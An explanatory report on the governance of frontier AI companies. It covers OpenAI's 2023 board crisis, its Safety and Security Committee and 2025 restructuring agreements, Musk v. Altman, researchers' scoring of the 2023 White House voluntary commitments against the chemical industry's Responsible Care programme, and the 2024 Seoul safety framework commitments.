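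On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In their public statement, they gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

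On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had acted over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. In doing so, he ruled out the explanations most likely to win the board sympathy. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

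Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. By then Murati was trying to bring him back, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The letter also claimed that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

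The board gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman accepted an independent investigation and did not immediately get his board seat back.

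The law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. The firm found that trust had broken down, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

Nobody showed that the directors lacked the power to dismiss Altman. But they controlled a legal entity, and most of what made it valuable could move elsewhere. Staff could resign at any time, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and already had rights to its existing technology. Once Nadella offered them jobs, employees could therefore expect to be doing much the same work within a few weeks. Without that offer, a threat by more than 700 people to quit would have been much less credible.

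This put even a director who cared only about the mission in a difficult position. Holding firm would have left the charity in control of a company with almost no staff. It might have delayed AI development a little, but the same researchers would have resumed their work at Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them and no cap on the owner's profits.

Another interpretation is that the board had a workable power to dismiss Altman but used it badly. It failed to persuade OpenAI's largest investor or staff, lost the support of its interim chief executive within two days, and then lost the support of one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. WilmerHale's summary criticised the board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

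The directors apparently had more reasons for the dismissal than they gave that week. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had let it learn of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected him to obstruct them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Both accounts come from people who wanted Altman removed, but publishing some of the evidence on the Friday might have made employees think harder before signing.

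The board lost so fast because it handled the dismissal badly. A well-prepared board might still have lost, since the employees would still have had shares to sell and Microsoft would still have had the computers. Dismissing a popular chief executive also forces everyone in a company to take sides. OpenAI's later arrangements rely more on powers that don't, such as ordering the company to hold back one model for a month.

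### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike had left. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to produce the first set. Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism of the company's priorities.

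The committee's membership and authority changed over the next four months. OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and studies how to make AI models robust, to the board and the committee. In September 2024 the board widened the committee's authority in a written resolution. Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee.

### The first restructuring plan and the attorneys general

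Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that ran the whole business. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with a staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. In decisions about safety, the corporation's directors would at most have had to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, and only large stockholders could have sued them for failing to do so.

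OpenAI could not easily restructure alone, because attorneys general supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

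In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank if the restructuring fell through. Former employees and outside campaigners had also been pressing them to stop the plan.

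OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta said that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and give priority to safety, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and compared the result with what had come before and what OpenAI had first proposed:

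| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority stockholder's rights | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit gets profits above a cap | Yes | No | No |
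| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

### What the agreements require

The restructuring agreements are Delaware's statement that it would not object and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two documents impose nearly the same terms.

The most unusual term is the mission-only rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot defend a risky release by saying that they balanced the danger against the revenue, as an ordinary PBC's directors could.

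The rule removes one reason for moving quickly but leaves others that concern the mission. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI releases a model before a less careful rival does, or that the company needs revenue to stay at the frontier and influence how the technology develops. The rule also covers only "safety and security issues". The memorandum says these include all the SSC's decisions but does not otherwise define them. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not clearly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could also conflict.

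The SSC has the most direct power. It remains a committee of the Foundation's board, and it can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls below the risk thresholds at which the company's own rules would stop a release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the SSC an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

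The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's approval for any change to its stated mission and for any new stock that would carry votes for directors. If the Foundation reasonably needs staff or technology for its own work, the company must provide them free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on how much is reasonable. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware's PBC statute does not require.

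The Charter also survived. The company must publish it as a description of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain treats this as a renewed promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it instead, but concedes that the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

### What the nonprofit lost

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could decide anything, including what products to build, how much to spend on safety research and which deals to sign. The Foundation can now decide these directly only if they count as safety and security issues. It can replace the company's directors if it dislikes their commercial choices, but removing people is a blunt way to control decisions, and it failed when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

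The Foundation also lost any special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI, so the Foundation would have to use the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to keep an AGI system off the market.

The financial exchange is harder to value. The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the cap and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI becomes very valuable but doesn't earn the extraordinary profits the cap was designed for, the Foundation is far better off than it was with 2%. If AGI does bring in those profits, the public may have given up much more than it received. OpenAI has not published enough detail about the old caps or the warrant for outsiders to calculate the value of the exchange.

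The warrant also rewards growth. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic's Trust has no such financial interest. The SSC's members must ignore stockholders' returns when they judge a model, but they belong to a charity whose future giving depends on those returns.

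Other stockholders gained a power too. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though never more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft's stake was 27%, Gioino (2026) reports. If votes followed the stakes at the time of the restructuring, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of everyone else's shares:

66.7% ÷ (100% − 26%) ≈ 90%

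Without Microsoft, the remaining investors would have had only 47% of the votes, too few to remove a director. New share issues may weaken the Foundation's position over time. But only the Foundation can fill a vacancy, so investors who remove a director they dislike cannot choose the replacement.

### Who can enforce the agreements

One way the attorneys general can enforce the agreements is to go to court. If OpenAI breaks a specific term, such as the duty to publish an annual report, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides have accepted. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, so the commitments in it are much harder to withdraw than the promise of compute for Superalignment, which OpenAI's executives could abandon on their own.

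The memorandum is less helpful if the SSC fails to act, because it gives the committee authority to halt a release but does not say when it must. An attorney general who thought the SSC had allowed the release of a dangerous model would have to rely on charity law instead and argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain believes this could work if the committee had failed to act for commercial reasons. Motive is difficult to prove, though, so the group wants the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions.

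To keep California's attorney general informed, senior people at the company must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not itself let the attorney general block the change, so an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or prepare a case.

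The memorandum sets no fines and leaves other legal claims open. California's November 2026 lawsuit names both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes a public nuisance claim as well as the one over business practices.

Members of the public are the Foundation's beneficiaries, but they cannot enforce the agreements themselves. They have to rely on two elected officials, whose priorities may change and whose successors may care less about enforcement.

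### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk tried to enforce the mission without the attorneys general. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. He also owned xAI, a direct competitor, which made him an awkward representative of the public interest. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit.

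The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk lost because a jury advising the judge found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

The result settled little about who may enforce a charitable mission. The judge allowed a donor's claim to reach trial, so she evidently did not think that only attorneys general could bring one. But the finding that Musk sued too late left open whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor in a similar position, because a charity can drift from its purpose over many years. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift will have little harm to show, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline.

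### The record under the new structure

The trial produced the best public evidence on whether the SSC uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said that the committee's frequent requests for more information before its final review had also delayed models, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

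This is sworn testimony that a body with a public mission delayed a frontier developer's products, and nothing comparable is on record for Anthropic's Trust. But the testimony leaves a lot out, and Not For Private Gain lacked details of when and why the SSC had used its authority. Those details matter because a three-month delay despite a competitor's launch would show real independence, whereas a three-day wait for a missing test result would be routine. The committee has had much of its authority since September 2024, so the delays may predate the restructuring and are not safe evidence that the agreements work. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

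The committee's resources are a bigger worry. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. As of September 2026, the Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that it employed anyone to help the committee. The group also could not tell whether the committee had known about the containment failures that preceded the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agreements allowed the Foundation to demand staff from the company, so if the committee is short of help, the Foundation's board is partly to blame.

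At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company employs the researchers, which is true. But he did not mention that the agreements give the Foundation final authority over safety.

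The two boards still have mostly the same members. Kolter was for a time the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and the agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI instead appointed two banking executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers.

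On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second nonprofit-only director. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published on the agreements' first anniversary, suggests that the appointment was a public relations move that did the bare minimum. The timing fits that reading, but the choice of Christiano fits it less well, because a company that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less likely to embarrass it. When he joined, Christiano wrote publicly that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the near term and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track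 to reduce it to an acceptable level, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, which the Foundation is supposed to oversee. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, most voters would be judging themselves and their closest colleagues. The agreements address this conflict through an annual training session on the duties directors owe to each body, which the company's chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers.

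Some directors also have outside business interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies.

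Critics also object that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement, a change that Gioino reported in February 2026. The change matters less than it sounds because the agreements tie directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, found that OpenAI had complied with the requirement to leave that mission unchanged. The new wording may still reflect the company's priorities.

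OpenAI says the structure is working and getting stronger. When it appointed Christiano, the Foundation said that governance improves with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework. Most of the evidence that would confirm or refute this is private. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 concessions and rated OpenAI compliant on five. It presumed compliance on eight more, largely because it had no sign of a breach, and considered three potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation resources, and the requirement for a mostly independent board. It rated one partly met and one uncertain. The remaining two concerned the second nonprofit-only director, who has since been appointed, and the first annual report.

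That report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and if it has since, the report has attracted very little notice. Under the memorandum, the report need only demonstrate "progress toward its mission", so a favorable account of useful products and charitable grants might be enough. Not For Private Gain asked for the text of the SSC's approval right, the dates of its delays and the reasons for them, and its staff and budget figures. OpenAI could publish most of this without helping competitors.

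## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored on them

OpenAI and 15 other companies made commitments to the White House from July 2023 onwards. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government. Nobody could take the companies to court for breaking them, whereas California can sue OpenAI if it breaks its restructuring agreements. Researchers have scored all 16 companies on how well they can show that they kept their White House commitments.

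### What the companies promised

In 2023 the US government's main guidance on AI risks was voluntary, and the Biden administration sought specific promises directly from companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, when the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

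The administration did not present the promises as a substitute for law. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text. The companies made eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outside experts.
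2. Work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and insiders. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI generated a sound or an image.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what people should use them for.
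7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments were worded precisely enough that a company could clearly break them. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", so anyone could notice a major release without a report. They also agreed to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it", which is just as clear, but only people inside a company can tell whether it complies.

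Other parts of the commitments are almost impossible to break. A company that promises to "work toward" sharing information can meet that promise by holding a few meetings. The seventh commitment is even vaguer, because the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without mentioning budgets, staff or authority.

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4. A company a little behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that those commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best. This extended the commitments to companies behind the frontier, but they still didn't apply if a company released a second model only as powerful as its best.

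A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their schemes left out jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He said that even a scheme with large exclusions arguably complied with the commitments' wording.

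He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. This was closer to a breach, because the text tells companies to give that risk significant attention in their red-teaming. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which it could consider a precursor. The White House had not named anyone to decide whether that met the commitment.

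### How the scoring worked

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to replace case-by-case arguments with a score. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 decisions.

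A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched for material published up to 31 December 2024, by hand and with the help of an AI search tool. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

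Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, and all four settled the disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But if each scorer awarded about half the points, they would have agreed on roughly 50% by chance, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

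OpenAI's result on securing model weights shows how the scoring works:

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for weights | OpenAI had built secure research environments that protect weights | 1 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | No evidence | 0 |
| Access only for staff who need it | OpenAI had built a service to control access to weights and other sensitive resources | 1 |

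OpenAI therefore scored 2 out of 3 (66.7%) on this commitment. It earned 25 points across all 30 indicators, for an overall score of 83.3%.

The reference beside the zero in that table is a 2024 news story headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". OpenAI may well have been building the kind of programme the indicator covers, but it had not described one in public, and the study's rules did not allow a point to be awarded on the basis of a press report.

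### What the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. In the shortened conference version of October 2025, Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The full version of August 2025 has the same three figures in its charts but higher ones in its text. Anthropic's 24 points in the detailed score sheet match the 80%, so the lower figures are probably right.

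The average company scored 52% in the full version. In the conference version, the average is 53.3% in the body and 54% in the abstract. By any of these figures, the average company could document only about half of what it had promised.

The averages for each commitment, from the full version, vary much more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% |
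| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for finding flaws has only two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much in a company's total score. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average score would fall to 48%.

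The 92% for watermarking is misleading because companies whose models produce no sound or images generally received all four points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Companies whose models do produce sound or images still averaged about 84%, so watermarking probably still has the best record of any commitment.

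The companies scored worst on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, the figure in both versions' abstracts. The body of the conference version has 22.9% instead, or 11 points out of 48. The difference is probably due to Palantir, which receives all three points by default in one table of the full version, on the ground that it does not develop frontier models. Under either figure, most companies had published nothing that showed they were protecting their weights as promised.

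Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is odd because that promise is among the easiest on the list to keep.

### Disclosure and compliance

A company with a low score may still have good practices. The companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, and some had good reasons not to publish more. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights, for example, could help a thief. The researchers accept this but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could presumably have disclosed more without much danger.

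A high score doesn't show that a company's conduct was good overall. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, although it disbanded the Superalignment team the same year.

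Some points may have been awarded in error. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, which ranked first, a point for extending its bug bounty program to problems with its models, citing the company's 2023 announcement of the program. But Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that the program excluded such problems. The two assessments are hard to reconcile.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because Salesforce and Meta got credit for work they had started before making them. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, and the researchers cite a 2019 announcement as evidence. Two of Meta's points rest on projects it had publicised in 2022.

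To find an effect, researchers would need scores from before and after each signing, and scores over the same period for similar companies that did not sign:

effect = signatories' change − non-signatories' change

Suppose signatories' average score rose from 35% to 52% while comparable non-signatories' average rose from 30% to 42%. The commitments could account for at most 5 of the signatories' 17 points, because the other 12 would probably have come anyway as the industry matured, customers asked questions and other governments made demands. Even those 5 points might reflect existing differences between companies that choose to sign and those that don't. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison because they scored only signatories, and only once.

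The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 42.5% in the full version. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cutoff. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

Inflection's score suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early, although one company is weak evidence. Inflection signed on the first day and scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signatories, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%.

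Apple's low score has possible explanations besides late signatories taking the promises lightly. Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff. It also makes image-generating models and earned none of the four watermarking points, which companies without image or audio models received automatically. Without such models, Apple would have scored 8 out of 30, or 27%, twice its actual result. Apple did some red-teaming, but it lost points because its report did not specify which risks it had tested for.

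The Frontier Model Forum is the most likely example of the commitments having a real effect. The companies promised to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one the same month. They may have planned it anyway, but companies find it easier to set up a shared body when their rivals publicly agree to do the same, and a government can arrange that agreement without passing a law.

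### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had tried something similar decades earlier, and researchers studied how it affected their behaviour. Public trust in the industry collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering areas such as pollution and emergency planning. All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt it.

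King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes an industry program whose design resembles the White House commitments. The program's codes told companies to reduce waste but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A board member of the industry association that ran the program called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes but had never done so.

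King and Lenox tested two rival theories by comparing members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it. One holds that such programmes work even without penalties, because executives are embarrassed to lag behind their peers, absorb new norms and learn better methods from each other. The other predicts that companies will accept the good publicity without doing the work. Lenox said they used a sample of 1,500 companies and controlled for plant size and product type, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

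Members improved, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

They give two reasons why a programme like this can go wrong. The first is adverse selection, which affects who joins. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, the badge is worth most to a company with a poor record, because it brings respectability the company could not earn on its own. A company with a better record gains less, because the badge makes it look like every other member. The second is moral hazard, which affects what members do after joining. If nobody checks, a company can adopt the codes on paper, save the cost of following them, and still cite its membership after an accident as proof that it took safety seriously.

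A simple comparison cannot fully separate these explanations from a third, that companies with harder pollution problems were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this problem more directly in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of the average decline.

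That result is much stronger than anything available on the White House commitments, largely because the data were better. American chemical plants had to report their toxic releases to the federal government whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so the researchers could measure what companies did instead of what they chose to publicise. No comparable public record exists of how well AI companies guard their weights or how thoroughly they test their models.

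The parallel is closer for moral hazard than for adverse selection. An AI company could have signed in 2023, taken part in a White House announcement and changed nothing without being caught. But the commitments did not obviously attract the worst performers. The first signers were mostly the leading developers, and they later scored best. The administration also brought the companies together itself, which may have made it harder to join just to improve a company's reputation. A proper test would need scores for companies that did not sign.

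The industry added third-party certification to Responsible Care starting in 2005. Certification should have helped if the lack of verification was the problem, but the evidence is unsettled. In an early draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that it reduced emissions from members' plants relative to other plants, but did not change their relative rate of decline. Another draft of the analysis found no statistically significant effect.

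In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that successful programmes often use impartial third parties to verify compliance, and also need outside pressure, such as campaigning groups or a credible threat of regulation. The White House commitments never had third-party verification, though companies initially faced a threat of regulation because the administration that obtained the commitments was also promising legislation.

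### Where the commitments stand now

Donald Trump removed much of that pressure when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments themselves "were not undone", as Wang and colleagues noted later that year. The companies had made them, so the government could not cancel them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists them as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and classes them as enacted by the private sector.

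This also means that any signatory can withdraw without permission. The text provides no penalty for withdrawing publicly or for quietly ceasing to comply. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping the commitments might still face a case under consumer-protection law, but that case would depend on what the company told the public, not on any duty in the commitments.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". SB 53, a California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, covers some of the same issues, but not watermarking or research on cancer and climate change. A company could argue that the commitments have partly expired, and the text gives nobody the authority to decide whether they have.

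## The 2024 Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the next large set of promises after the White House commitments. The companies agreed to say in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, which the White House commitments did not include. Nine of the 16 had already made the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and six companies based outside the United States, including Mistral AI in France, Zhipu AI in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

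### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which the companies undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, with examples and an explanation of how they chose them
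- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what they would do if a model reached one, and carry on only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it
- "in the extreme", agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution could keep the risk below the threshold
- tell the public how they were carrying all this out, unless doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit
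- explain how outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing the risks, if they were involved at all

The companies also repeated the eight White House promises in much the same words.

The promise to stop is far stronger than anything in the White House text. But the company chooses the threshold, tests the model against it, and judges whether its precautions are good enough. It could keep the promise without ever having to stop by setting thresholds that no model will reach. The signatories tried to limit this discretion by agreeing that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

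The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, and they committed to publicly explaining any changes and the reasons for them. No one is assigned to judge whether those reasons are good enough.

### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea. By December 2025, 12 companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them and counted how many contained each of nine parts:

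| Part | What it covers | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment precautions | Stopping users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | Preventing theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for stronger precautions | 9 |
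| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing hard enough to bring out everything the model can do | 7 |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties precautions to capability thresholds. In the version METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have suitable security while developing the model and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.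 At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

"Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what the novice could do with the model to what the novice could do with only the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every model could look like a small step, and the industry's models could become very dangerous without any company crossing its threshold.

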